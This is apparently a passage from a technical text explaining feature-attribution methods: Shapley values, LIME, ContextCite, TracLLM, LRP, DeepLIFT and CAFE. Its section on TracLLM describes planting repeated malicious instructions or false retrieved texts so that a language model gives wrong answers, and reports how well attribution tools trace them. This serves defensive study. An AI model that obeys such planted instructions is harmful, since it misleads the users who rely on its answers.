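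That division is sensible, but it affects what a sign can mean. In the model 2x − y, the conditional attribution for y is positive because cases with a high y tend to have high scores. Reading the plus sign as "a high y raises the model's score" gets the direction wrong, since the model subtracts y. Independent replacement seems better for signed statements about the model's own behaviour, although its results are only as good as the model's behaviour on unfamiliar combinations of inputs.

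Analysts who report using SHAP may have used different versions of Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee introduced the name in 2017 for Shapley values based on conditional averages. To make the calculation practical, they then assumed that features are independent, which makes it the same as independent replacement. The software library that grew out of their paper is also called SHAP, and it offers several algorithms with different value functions.

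### Computing the values

An exact calculation that treats the model as a black box needs v(S) for all 2ⁿ combinations of features. With 20 features, there are 1,048,576 combinations. Averaging each over 100 reference rows brings one explanation to about 105 million runs of the model.

The simplest shortcut is to sample orders at random. Each order needs n + 1 values of v, and the estimated attributions always add up to the correct total. Each attribution's standard error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of orders. For the loan applicant's accounts, an order gives either +8 or +4, so the standard error is 2 after one order and 0.2 after a hundred. An error of 0.2 can't plausibly change the sign of +6, but it could easily change the sign of a value near zero.

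KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's model-agnostic method, obtains the values from a regression:

1. Choose a sample of combinations S, each containing some of the features but not all of them.
2. Compute v(S) for each by running the model with the absent features filled in from the reference rows.
3. Find the attributions that satisfy completeness and best predict v(S) − v(∅) as the sum of the attributions of the features in S.

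The regression weights each combination by (n − 1) / [C(n, s) · s · (n − s)], where s is the number of features in S and C(n, s) is the number of sets of that size. Very small and very large sets get the most weight. Lundberg and Lee proved that if the sample includes every combination, the regression with these weights gives the exact Shapley values.

For the loan score, the two combinations to fit are accounts only, with a score of 8, and missed payment only, with a score of 0, weighted equally. The attributions must sum to 4, so if the accounts get φ, the missed payment gets 4 − φ. The squared error is (8 − φ)² + (0 − (4 − φ))², which is smallest at φ = 6.

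Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) presented TreeSHAP, which needs no sampling, in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*. Whether a combination of features leads to a particular leaf depends only on the features that the tree tests on the way there, so the algorithm can ignore the rest. As it moves down a tree, it tracks what share of the combinations of each size would take each branch, so it doesn't have to follow them one by one. For T trees with up to L leaves each and a depth of D, the number of steps grows in proportion to T·L·D². A thousand trees with 64 leaves and a depth of six need a few million basic steps per prediction, however many columns the table has.

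When a tree tests an absent feature, the original TreeSHAP follows both branches and weights them by how many training rows went each way. A later version fills in absent features from reference rows, as KernelSHAP does, and takes longer with more rows. The original version only roughly approximates conditioning, though people often describe it as conditional. For example, if a tree reproduces f = x by splitting on x alone, it never tests the copy y, so TreeSHAP gives y zero, while proper conditioning would give it 1/2.

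Estimation errors may be large in practice. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) compares the SHAP library with a logic-based method on a network in which some inputs have only zero-weight connections to the hidden layer, so they can't affect the output. These inputs still made up an average of 47% of the features whose SHAP scores passed the threshold for relevance. With independent replacement, the exact Shapley value of such a feature is zero by the dummy axiom, so sampling error most likely explains these scores.

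### The objection from logic

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva have argued since 2023 that even exact Shapley values can mislead, an objection that more computing would not answer. They use a logical standard. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at the input's values guarantees the prediction, whatever the other features do. A feature is relevant if it belongs to some sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any member were removed, and irrelevant if it belongs to no such set.

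Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, show that an irrelevant feature can get a non-zero Shapley value, that a relevant one can get zero, and that an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one. A small classifier from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, has all three faults. It predicts class 1 if x₁ = 1, and otherwise class 0 or class 2, depending on x₂:

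| x₁ | x₂ | Predicted class | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | the baseline |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | x₁ only |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | x₂ only |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | the input |

Fixing x₁ = 1 guarantees class 1, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is irrelevant. The Shapley values here use the class number as the score. Adding x₁ first raises the score by 1, and adding it second lowers the score from 2 to 1. Its Shapley value is the average of these changes, which is 0 even though x₁ decides the prediction. Adding x₂ first raises the score by 2 and adding it second changes nothing, so x₂ gets all the credit, with a value of +1, despite being irrelevant.

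A different baseline doesn't remove the problem. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, work through a three-feature classifier, using averages over all possible inputs instead of a single baseline. It predicts class 1 whenever x₁ = 1, and 0, 4 or 7 otherwise. Adding x₁ changes the average output as follows:

| Features already present | Average before | Average after | Change | Weight |
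|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 17/12 | 1 | −5/12 | 1/3 |
| x₂ | 5/3 | 1 | −2/3 | 1/6 |
| x₃ | 1/2 | 1 | +1/2 | 1/6 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 1/2 | 1 | +1/2 | 1/3 |

The weighted changes add up to exactly zero. The two irrelevant features get 1/12 and −1/2. Every combination of values is equally likely in this example, so the features are independent, the two value functions agree, and the debate about conditioning doesn't affect the result.

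Part of the problem in both classifiers comes from the target score. Class numbers are labels, so class 2 is not twice as much as class 1. If the score is instead 1 when the prediction is class 1 and 0 otherwise, the two-feature classifier gives x₁ an attribution of 1 and x₂ an attribution of 0. Létoffé and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this repair on six small decision trees. The SHAP tool ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 of the 112 possible inputs, and the repaired version never did. The trees came from earlier work on the failures of SHAP, so these results don't show how often this happens with ordinary models.

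But changing the target score isn't a complete defence. Létoffé and colleagues show that classifiers with only two classes can also produce misleading values, and they give another example using a regression tree, whose outputs are numbers rather than classes. The tree returns 1 if x₁ = 1. If x₁ = 0, it returns −1/2 when x₂ = 0 and 3/2 when x₂ = 1. The average output over all four inputs is 3/4. At the input (1, 1), the average is 1 with x₁ fixed, 5/4 with x₂ fixed and 1 with both fixed. The Shapley value of x₁ is therefore (1/4 − 1/4)/2 = 0, and that of x₂ is (1/2 + 0)/2 = 1/4. In their 2026 overview, Létoffé and colleagues extend the example to models whose output varies continuously with the inputs.

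### The repaired scores

The critics keep Shapley's formula but replace the value function with one where v(S) is 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. A feature then gets an attribution of zero exactly when it is irrelevant. For the two-feature classifier, the attributions are (1, 0), which is correct by their standard.

These scores are never negative. A set of features that guarantees the prediction still guarantees it with another feature added, so adding a feature can't lower v. For the loan applicant, neither the accounts nor the missed payment alone guarantees a score of 4, but together they do, so each gets 1/2. These values correctly show that both features are necessary for this exact score, but they don't show that one raised it and the other lowered it, so they can't replace a signed attribution.

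They are also harder to compute. Létoffé and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard for a class of logical circuits on which ordinary SHAP values take only polynomial time. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) presents a practical tool, nuSHAP, which estimates the scores by sampling orders. For complex models, nuSHAP checks the guarantee only against a finite sample of inputs, which weakens the guarantee considerably. If the sample is a training table and no other row shares the input's exact income, then fixing income alone counts as sufficient, because no other row is left to test it against.

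The 2026 overview compares the top five features from nuSHAP and SHAP on eleven datasets, using the same samples for both tools. Overlap ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. Létoffé and colleagues see "essentially no correlation" in the results. That description fits the MNIST images of handwritten digits, where the mean overlap was 0.0, but not the small iris dataset, where it was 0.84. A low overlap shows that the tools measure different things, and it counts against SHAP only for someone who already accepts the logical standard.

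### What a defender can answer

In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva report the main reply to their criticism, which is that Shapley values and logical relevance are unrelated measures of importance, so a mismatch between them isn't an error. They respond that a feature on which the whole prediction depends should not get a score that means it has no importance. They also cite Štrumbelj and Kononenko's statement, in a 2010 paper on Shapley values, that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero.

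The reply to these counterexamples is stronger than critics of Shapley values acknowledge. The dummy axiom gives a value of zero to a feature that doesn't change v in any combination. In the two-feature classifier, x₂ does change v when x₁ is absent, so the axiom doesn't apply to it. The axiom also doesn't imply that a feature with a value of zero has no influence. The counterexamples refute a common description of Shapley values but don't affect the mathematics.

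But most people interpret the attributions according to the common description. In the regression tree, x₂ has an attribution of +1/4, yet changing x₂ alone leaves the output at 1. Changing x₁ alone, from 1 to 0, raises the output to 3/2, although x₁ has an attribution of zero. A reader who used the attributions to find which feature would change this prediction would choose the wrong one. The attribution of x₂ is correct, but it describes how the output compares with an average over inputs that include x₁ = 0.

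Two researchers quoted in the 2026 overview also defend SHAP on its record, saying that it has contributed to discoveries in science and business and that the original paper had more than 34,000 citations by May 2025. Létoffé and colleagues answer that popularity can't establish rigour, and they want the most significant conclusions based on SHAP reassessed. In a July 2026 conference talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Marques-Silva (2026) went further and called rigorous explainability with SHAP a myth. The counterexamples rule out treating a SHAP ranking as a guarantee about a single prediction, but they don't show how often the rankings mislead on models people use, because exact values and logical relevance are both hard to compute for large models.

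## Local surrogate models, from LIME to language-model contexts

KernelSHAP's regression is a variant of LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), an older method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* LIME fits a simple surrogate model to the complicated model's outputs near one input and uses the surrogate's coefficients as the attributions. KernelSHAP chooses the regression weights so that these coefficients are Shapley values. Other weights, and other ways of altering the input, give different numbers and sometimes different signs.

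### How LIME works

LIME starts by dividing the input into parts that a person can recognise. For text these are words, and for images they are patches of similar pixels. The model itself may use something less readable, such as embeddings. The method then has five steps:

1. Make altered copies of the input by switching off random parts, which means deleting words or greying out patches.
2. Run the model on each copy and record the target score. Ribeiro and colleagues use the probability of one class.
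3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from which parts are present, using only a few of them.
5. Read the coefficients as attributions.

In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g)

Here z is an altered copy, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which parts z contains. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω(g) penalises complexity. In the original version, it is zero if g uses at most K parts and infinite otherwise.

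In the paper's opening example, a model predicts that a patient has flu. Sneezing and headache get positive coefficients, and the absence of fatigue gets a negative one. For photographs, Ribeiro and colleagues show only the patches with positive coefficients, so the reader sees no evidence against the class.

Even these one-sided pictures can reveal a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted the classifier before seeing LIME's explanations and 3 did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. In another test, on models that used at most ten known words per prediction, LIME found over 90% of those words. The test did not check whether LIME gave them the right signs.

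### Two ways to alter the loan applicant

For the loan applicant, with four open accounts and one missed payment, the sign of a coefficient depends on how the analyst alters the input. One option is to switch each feature between the applicant's value and the baseline of zero. The four combinations have scores of 0, 8, 0 and 4, and with equal weights the best linear fit is

score ≈ 1 + 6 · (accounts present) − 2 · (missed payment present)

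The attributions are +6 and −2. The surrogate misses all four scores by one point because a linear model can't represent the interaction.

These numbers match the Shapley values only because there are two features. In general, equal weights give each feature its Banzhaf value, which is its average effect over all combinations of the others. Completeness can then fail. If the score is the product of three features that are each 1 when present and 0 when absent, each feature gets 1/4, so the attributions add up to 3/4 although the score rises from 0 to 1.

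The other option is to add random noise to the applicant's numbers. If the noise is u₁ for accounts and u₂ for missed payments, the score becomes

f(4 + u₁, 1 + u₂) = 4 − 3u₁ − 4u₂ − u₁² − u₁u₂

If the noise is independent, Gaussian and centred on zero, the last two terms are uncorrelated with u₁ and u₂, so they don't affect the coefficients given enough samples. The regression then returns −3 and −4, the slopes at the applicant's values, however wide the noise is. For models that aren't quadratic, it returns the slope averaged over the noise, much as SmoothGrad does.

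| How the analyst alters the input | Weights | Open accounts | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise around (4, 1) | equal | −3 | −4 |
| On and off against (0, 0) | equal | +6 | −2 |
| On and off against (0, 0) | a third as much for each feature switched off | +5 | −3 |
| On and off against (0, 0) | almost all on the copies nearest the applicant | +4 | −4 |

The last two rows show that as LIME's closeness weights become more concentrated, the coefficients approach the effects of resetting one feature at a time. They never approach the slopes, because the smallest available change still removes all four accounts. An explanation can therefore be "local" in LIME's sense and have the opposite sign from the slope. The third row also breaks completeness, since +5 and −3 add up to 2 instead of 4.

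### What the sparsity penalty does to small coefficients

Finding the best K parts exactly would take too many comparisons, so LIME selects them with the lasso. This is a form of regression that adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The penalty shrinks every coefficient towards zero and sets the smallest ones to exactly zero.

Suppose the lasso minimises half the average squared error plus λ times the sum of absolute coefficients. For the loan applicant, with equal weights on the four combinations, λ = 0.25 changes the coefficients from +6 and −2 to +5 and −1. With λ = 0.5 they become +4 and 0, so the missed payment drops out of the explanation even though it halves the applicant's score. The lasso can therefore give a zero coefficient to an input that does affect the output, if the effect is small relative to the penalty.

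LIME uses the lasso only to select parts of the input, then refits the chosen parts by weighted least squares. The refit undoes the shrinkage of their weights, but the other parts stay at zero. In a long document, many words that each lower the score slightly could all be dropped this way, leaving a list with only positive words.

### Why coefficients change between runs

LIME draws its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same input can give different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to sampling noise because it gives more weight to copies near the input. But if the weight is concentrated on a few nearby copies, they determine most of the fit, and the coefficients can vary more between runs.

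With 100 noisy copies of the loan applicant and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the coefficient of −3 for accounts has a standard error of about 0.4, so another sample would almost certainly give the same sign. The sign is less reliable for the earlier borrower whose accounts add 5 points when the missed payments are absent and subtract 5 when they are present. With equal weights, the exact coefficient is 0. A random sample will usually contain slightly more information about one case than the other, so the accounts will look helpful in some runs and harmful in others. A larger sample brings the coefficient closer to 0, but either sign remains equally likely.

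There are a few practical remedies:

- With few features, run every combination. Ten features need only 1,024 model runs, and the result has no sampling error.
- With many features, draw more samples.
- Repeat the whole procedure with new samples and report how often each feature gets a plus or a minus. A feature whose sign keeps changing should be reported as having no clear direction.

Fixing the random seed makes the software give the same answer each time, but it doesn't make that answer more accurate. Ribeiro and colleagues also suggest reporting how well the surrogate fits the altered copies, which checks for a different fault. The loan regression on all four combinations, for example, gives the same result every time but predicts every score incorrectly.

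### Attributing a reply to sentences in its context

Language models often answer questions from documents supplied along with the question, which make up the context. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, adapt LIME to find which sentences in the context led to a reply:

1. Generate a reply from the full context and keep its wording fixed.
2. Remove a random selection of sentences, keeping each with a probability of one half.
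3. Compute the probability p that the model would give the original reply from what remains, and convert it to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, usually 32 times or more.
5. Fit a lasso regression of the log-odds on which sentences were present, with equal weights on all the samples.

A sentence's attribution is its weight in this regression. Removing a sentence with a positive weight makes the reply less probable, while removing one with a negative weight makes it more probable. For example, if a reply has a probability of 0.5 and one sentence has a weight of −2, the surrogate predicts that removing that sentence would raise the log-odds from 0 to 2 and the probability to 0.88. The target score is the probability of the reply's exact wording, so a sentence could get a negative weight just by making a paraphrase more likely.

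Cohen-Wang and colleagues call these attributions contributive, because they concern what caused the reply. A corroborative attribution would list the sentences that support the reply. If the model misreads a sentence and so makes a false statement, the sentence should get a high contributive score even though it doesn't support the statement. When one model refused to summarise an article about a town in New York, ContextCite traced the refusal mainly to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire.

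One of the paper's examples uses 32 samples for a context of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression can't estimate 98 weights from 32 observations, but the lasso can if only a few sentences matter. In theory, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to k·log(d), where k is the number of sentences that matter and d is the total. With so few samples, the presence of some irrelevant sentence will correlate by chance with the presence of an important one. Among the 97 other sentences, the strongest such correlation is typically between 0.4 and 0.5, positive or negative. The lasso can then give the irrelevant sentence a small weight of either sign, so small ContextCite weights are unreliable without more samples.

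The larger weights seem to predict the effects of removals well. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, measured the rank correlation between ContextCite's predictions and the actual effects of random removals. For Llama 3 8B, it was between 0.87 and 0.97 on three standard datasets. A few important sentences could produce most of that correlation, so it is weak evidence that the other sentences' weights have the right signs.

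Removing a sentence can also change what its neighbours mean. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "he" refers to John. Attribution is also difficult when one part of a reply follows from another. If the model writes that a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34, the context sentence with his birth year may get no credit for the age, because the age follows from the model's own previous sentence.

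### Repeated information and TracLLM

Linear surrogates can also give sentences too little weight when several contain the same information. Suppose that any one of m sentences is enough to raise the log-odds of a reply by 10. Adding one of them makes a difference only if all the others are absent, which happens in a fraction 1/2^(m−1) of the random samples. With two such sentences, each gets a weight of 5, and with five, each gets 0.6. Removing one sentence at a time is even worse, because it gives them all a score of zero.

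This matters for detecting attacks, because an attacker may plant the same instruction in several places. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding such passages in long contexts. It divides the context into groups, computes a Shapley value for each, keeps the K groups with the highest values and splits them in half. It repeats the scoring and selection until each remaining group is a single passage. Each passage's final score is the highest it receives from three attribution methods.

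To test it, Wang and colleagues planted five malicious instructions in long documents, or five false texts in a search database, so that Llama 3.1 8B gave a wrong answer. Each method then selected five passages as the cause. The table gives precision, the share of the selected passages that were malicious.

| Dataset and attack | TracLLM | ContextCite | Each passage alone | Removing one at a time |
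|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, instructions | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| NarrativeQA, instructions | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| QMSum, instructions | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.19 |
| NQ, false texts | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA, false texts | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| MS-MARCO, false texts | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.34 |

Wang and colleagues gave ContextCite 500 samples so that it would take about as long as TracLLM, roughly 400 seconds per answer on MuSiQue. TracLLM was more precise on all six datasets. But the third method, which runs the model with each passage as its only context, did almost as well as TracLLM in about 4 seconds. TracLLM's advantage over this faster method is clearer with fewer malicious texts. With one planted instruction, TracLLM found 93% of the malicious passages and the faster method found 84%. When two planted instructions worked only in combination,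 the figures were 95% and 14%.

TracLLM is better for finding the passages responsible for an output than for signed attribution. When it estimates Shapley values, it averages only the largest 20% of a passage's contributions. Suppose a passage lowers the reply's probability by 0.2 in four out of five orders of adding the passages and raises it by 0.1 in the fifth. Its Shapley value is −0.14, but TracLLM would score it at +0.1. TracLLM also sets the score of every passage outside the top K to zero. Partly for this reason, it predicts the effect of removing passages less well than ContextCite does. In tests by Trinh and colleagues, TracLLM's rank correlations for Llama 3 8B were between 0.64 and 0.82.

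### Answers the model has already learned

When the context states a fact that the model already learned in training, removing the sentence that states it has little effect on the reply, so the sentence gets a low score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had pointed this out, and Trinh and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning three models on a collection of cybersecurity texts and comparing each model's attributions before and after. Their dataset has 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with a context containing three segments from the training texts and three based on texts that the model never saw.

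After fine-tuning, the scores from ContextCite, TracLLM and a third method based on the reply's probability shifted downwards. The scores from TokenShapley, which uses the model's internal representations instead, changed only slightly. The rankings changed for all four methods. The overlap between a method's rankings before and after fine-tuning ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. Two random rankings of six segments would average about 0.33, so the lowest overlap was close to chance.

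Trinh and colleagues conclude that the attributions are unfaithful when the context repeats what is in the model's weights. That is too strong for a contributive method, because if the model would give the same reply without a sentence, a score near zero correctly describes the effect of removing it. The fine-tuned model is also a different model, so its attributions can differ without being unfaithful. The finding does count against the common reading of a near-zero score as a sign that the sentence is irrelevant, since another sentence may repeat it or the model may have learned its content in training.

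Trinh and colleagues also tested whether the scores could distinguish the two kinds of segment. Every method performed close to chance (50%), and the best reached 52%. The methods weren't designed for this task, so the researchers had to add their own rules for converting scores into labels. These conversions failed, but better ones might exist. The correct labels also record where each segment came from, which may not be what the model relied on.

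### How many model calls are necessary

The direct way to measure the effect of removing each of n tokens from a prompt is to run the model n times, with a different token missing each time. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove that far fewer calls can be enough. With a probability of 99%, their algorithm estimates all n effects to within an error proportional to ε, using a number of calls proportional to

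√log(1/ε) / ε

or n calls, if that is smaller. For ε = 0.01 the formula gives about 215, before a constant factor, whether the prompt has ten thousand tokens or a million. They also prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm with the same kind of access can do better by more than a constant factor.

The algorithm represents the removal of each token as a variable that goes from 0 to 1 and expands the target score as a Taylor series in these variables. It computes the first-order terms exactly from the gradient and estimates the higher-order terms from random combinations of the variables. It directly measures the few tokens whose estimates look least reliable.

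The guarantee assumes stability, which means that the higher-order terms shrink very quickly and their total size does not grow with the length of the prompt. Liaw and colleagues found behaviour consistent with this in Llama-3.2-1B, a small model. Whether stability holds also depends on how the software turns a token partly off, and there is no standard method for doing this. A "call" here runs the model and also computes gradients and higher derivatives, which requires access to the model's internals.

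The sign of an estimate is reliable only when the effect is larger than the error. The estimates measure the effect of removing a sentence from the full context, while ContextCite's weights reflect removals from random combinations of sentences. If two sentences repeat each other, removing either one alone can have zero effect, however accurately the algorithm estimates it.

Many commercial models return only text, without the probabilities that ContextCite needs or the gradients that Liaw and colleagues use. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, train a separate network on a model's past prompts and replies. This network can identify the influential sentences in a new prompt without calling the original model. It labels each sentence only as influential or not, so it can't show that a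 sentence made the reply less likely.

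## Passing the output back layer by layer

Gradients, Shapley values and surrogates all measure how a model's output responds to changes in its input. Another option for a neural network is to run it once on the actual input and trace where the output came from. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced a way to do this called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

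Each unit j in a network multiplies its inputs xᵢ by weights wᵢⱼ, adds a constant called the bias to get a sum zⱼ, and applies an activation function such as the ReLU. LRP works backwards through these units:

1. Give the output unit a relevance equal to the target score.
2. Divide each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions xᵢwᵢⱼ to its sum.
3. Add up what each lower unit receives from all the units above it.
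4. Repeat until the relevance reaches the input features, where it becomes their attributions.

In symbols, the basic rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

Suppose a ReLU unit has inputs of 3 and 2, weights of +1 and −1, and no bias. Its sum is 3 − 2 = 1, so its output and its relevance are both 1. The first input contributed 3/1 of the sum and the second −2/1, so their relevances are +3 and −2.

The relevance in each layer adds up to the target score, a property called conservation. It resembles completeness, except that the total is the score itself rather than the score's difference from a baseline. Some of the relevance is assigned to biases. If the unit had a bias of 1, its output would be 2, and the inputs would still get +3 and −2, leaving +1 for the bias.

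Bach and colleagues read a positive attribution as evidence that what the classifier detects is present, and a negative one as evidence against it. When they applied the same principle to an older type of image classifier, the tails of aeroplanes consistently got negative scores for the class "aeroplane". The signs therefore show how the classifier treats a feature, not whether aeroplanes have it.

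### Rules for negative contributions

Conservation doesn't settle how to divide a unit's relevance. Bach and colleagues point this out with a rule that divides it by the absolute size of each contribution. The rule conserves the total perfectly but gives every input the same sign as the output. Researchers have since used several rules, which treat the example unit as follows:

| Rule | Input of 3, weight +1 | Input of 2, weight −1 |
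|---|---|---|
| Basic | +3 | −2 |
| Epsilon, with ε = 1 | +1.5 | −1 |
| Gamma, with γ = 1 | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Alpha-beta, with α = 2 and β = 1 | +2 | −1 |
| Positive-only (α = 1, β = 0) | +1 | 0 |
| Absolute size | +0.6 | +0.4 |

The epsilon rule adds a small number to the absolute value of the denominator, so that the shares stay finite when a unit's sum is close to zero. It never changes a sign at a single unit, but it loses some relevance, including half of it when ε = 1. The gamma rule gives extra weight to positive contributions and approaches the positive-only rule as γ grows (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025, *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*).

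The alpha-beta rule handles the two signs separately. The positive contributions share α times the unit's relevance and the negative ones share −β times it, where α − β = 1. (Bach and colleagues write the rule with α + β = 1, so that the same setting is α = 2, β = −1. Their own example, α = β = 1/2, gives both inputs +1/2, including the one that lowered the output.)

The negative contributions share a fixed multiple of the relevance, however small they are. If the second input falls from 2 to 0.1, the unit's output rises to 2.9, and the rule with α = 2 and β = 1 gives attributions of +5.8 and −2.9. The second input now lowers the output much less, yet its attribution is almost three times as negative as before. With this rule, the size of a negative score is therefore a poor measure of how much the input lowered the output.

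### When LRP is gradient times input

On a ReLU network, the basic rule gives the same attributions as gradient times input. To see why, suppose that every unit in one layer has the relevance Rⱼ = xⱼ · ∂f/∂xⱼ. This is true of the output, where both sides equal f. An active ReLU passes its sum on unchanged, so xⱼ = zⱼ, and an inactive one has no relevance to pass on. Summing over the active units gives

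Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · zⱼ · ∂f/∂xⱼ = xᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · ∂f/∂xⱼ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

The same relation then holds at each lower layer, down to the input. If the network has no biases, the attributions also add up exactly to the output. If it has biases, the two methods still agree, but the total can differ from the output by the amount the biases contribute.

The basic rule thus inherits the faults of gradient times input. The other rules escape this equivalence, but someone has to choose among them.

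### DeepLIFT

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, return to using a baseline, which they call the reference. Their method, DeepLIFT, runs the network on the input and the reference and explains the difference between the two outputs. For every unit it computes a multiplier, the change in output divided by the change in input, and it combines multipliers across layers much as the chain rule combines slopes.

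The Rescale rule defines the multiplier of an activation function as Δy/Δx, where Δx and Δy are the changes in the function's input and output from their reference values. This solves the saturation problem. In the earlier example, f(x) = 1 − max(1 − x, 0), moving from the reference x = 0 to x = 2 lowers the ReLU's input by 2 and its output by 1, so the multiplier is 1/2 and x gets the correct attribution of 1.

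Rescale also avoids sudden jumps. For a unit that computes max(x − 10, 0), gradient times input assigns −10 to the bias once x passes 10, and its attribution to x jumps from 0 to just over 10. The Rescale attribution to x rises smoothly from 0, because DeepLIFT assigns no contribution to biases.

Rescale can still hide an input's influence, and the example that Shrikumar and colleagues use is the minimum of two numbers. A network can compute it as

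min(x₁, x₂) = x₂ − max(x₂ − x₁, 0)

With an input of (1, 3) and a reference of (0, 0), the ReLU's input and output both rise by 2, so its multiplier is 1. Inside the ReLU, x₂ contributes +3 and x₁ −1. Subtracting these from the first term's contributions leaves 3 − 3 = 0 for x₂ and 0 − (−1) = +1 for x₁. The larger input, x₂, therefore has zero attribution, as it did with integrated gradients.

The RevealCancel rule treats the positive and negative parts of the ReLU's input separately. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes the positive part's effect as the average of its effects before and after the negative part is added. Here, adding the +3 raises the ReLU's output by 3 if it is added first and by 2 if it is added after the −1, so the positive part gets 2.5. The negative part gets −0.5. The attributions for the whole network become 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 for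 x₂ and 0.5 for x₁.

Shapley values also give an even split. *ISeeU* (2019), which applies DeepLIFT to a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, explains that RevealCancel computes Shapley values for the positive and negative parts at each unit. Chaining these results through many layers only approximates the Shapley values of the whole network.

### Keeping the two signs apart

A single score per feature can still conceal effects in opposite directions. Dejl, Ayoobi and colleagues (2023), in *CAFE*, use a network that outputs 1 if two binary inputs match and 0 if they don't:

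f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − max(x₁ − x₂, 0) − max(x₂ − x₁, 0)

The output is 1 at both the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1). Switching on either feature alone lowers it to 0, and then switching on the other returns it to 1. Integrated gradients, LRP and both DeepLIFT rules assign zero to each feature. Shapley values are also zero, because each feature contributes −1 when switched on first and +1 when switched on second, which average to 0.

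CAFE, short for Conflict-Aware Feature-wise Explanations, gives each feature one positive and one negative score. It carries both scores forward through the network, and a negative weight swaps them. At each activation function, a setting called conflict sensitivity controls how much CAFE counts effects that other features cancelled. At 0, it counts only effects that occurred, and at 1 it also counts the cancelled effects in full. With the setting at 1, each feature in the matching network gets +1 and −1, and the bias gets +1.

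Dejl and colleagues also show how attributions can grow far beyond the range of the output. They report scores for one GELU unit applied to 50x₁ − 51x₂. The GELU is a smooth relative of the ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, then flattens out at zero as they become more negative. Going from the baseline (1, 1) to the input (2, 2) lowers the unit's sum from −1 to −2 and raises its output by 0.11, from −0.16 to −0.05.

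| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −8.52 | +8.69 |
| Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT Rescale | −5.66 | +5.77 |
| LRP | +2.28 | −2.32 |
| DeepLIFT RevealCancel | +24.56 | −24.44 |
| CAFE, sensitivity 0 | +0.00 and −0.05 | +0.16 and −0.00 |
| CAFE, sensitivity 1 | +49.16 and −0.05 | +0.16 and −49.16 |

Rescale multiplies a change of +50 from x₁ and a change of −51 from x₂ by the same average slope of −0.11. The two products add up to the correct total, but x₂ can't have raised the output by 5.77, because lowering the unit's sum can raise the output by at most 0.16 from the baseline. CAFE prevents this by capping each score at the largest change that the activation function allows.

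The methods also disagree about both signs. Raising x₁ alone from the baseline would increase the output by 49.16, but once x₂ has risen, raising x₁ lowers it by 0.05. CAFE at full sensitivity reports both numbers. Readers need to know that its large scores include effects that never occurred, though these scores aren't errors.

To test the method, Dejl and colleagues trained networks on synthetic data in which some features cancel others. In the smallest ReLU networks, the typical error against the expected attributions was 0.35 for CAFE at full sensitivity, 1.59 for sampled Shapley values and 3.27 for LRP. The expected attributions came from the process that generated the data, which the networks may not have learned exactly. On five real datasets, they measured how well the scores predicted the effects of large perturbations, and CAFE's advantage was much smaller. At small perturbations,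 its best error on the COMPAS criminal-justice data was 10.73, against 10.75 for sampled Shapley values, and a gradient-based version of SHAP did slightly better than CAFE on census data.

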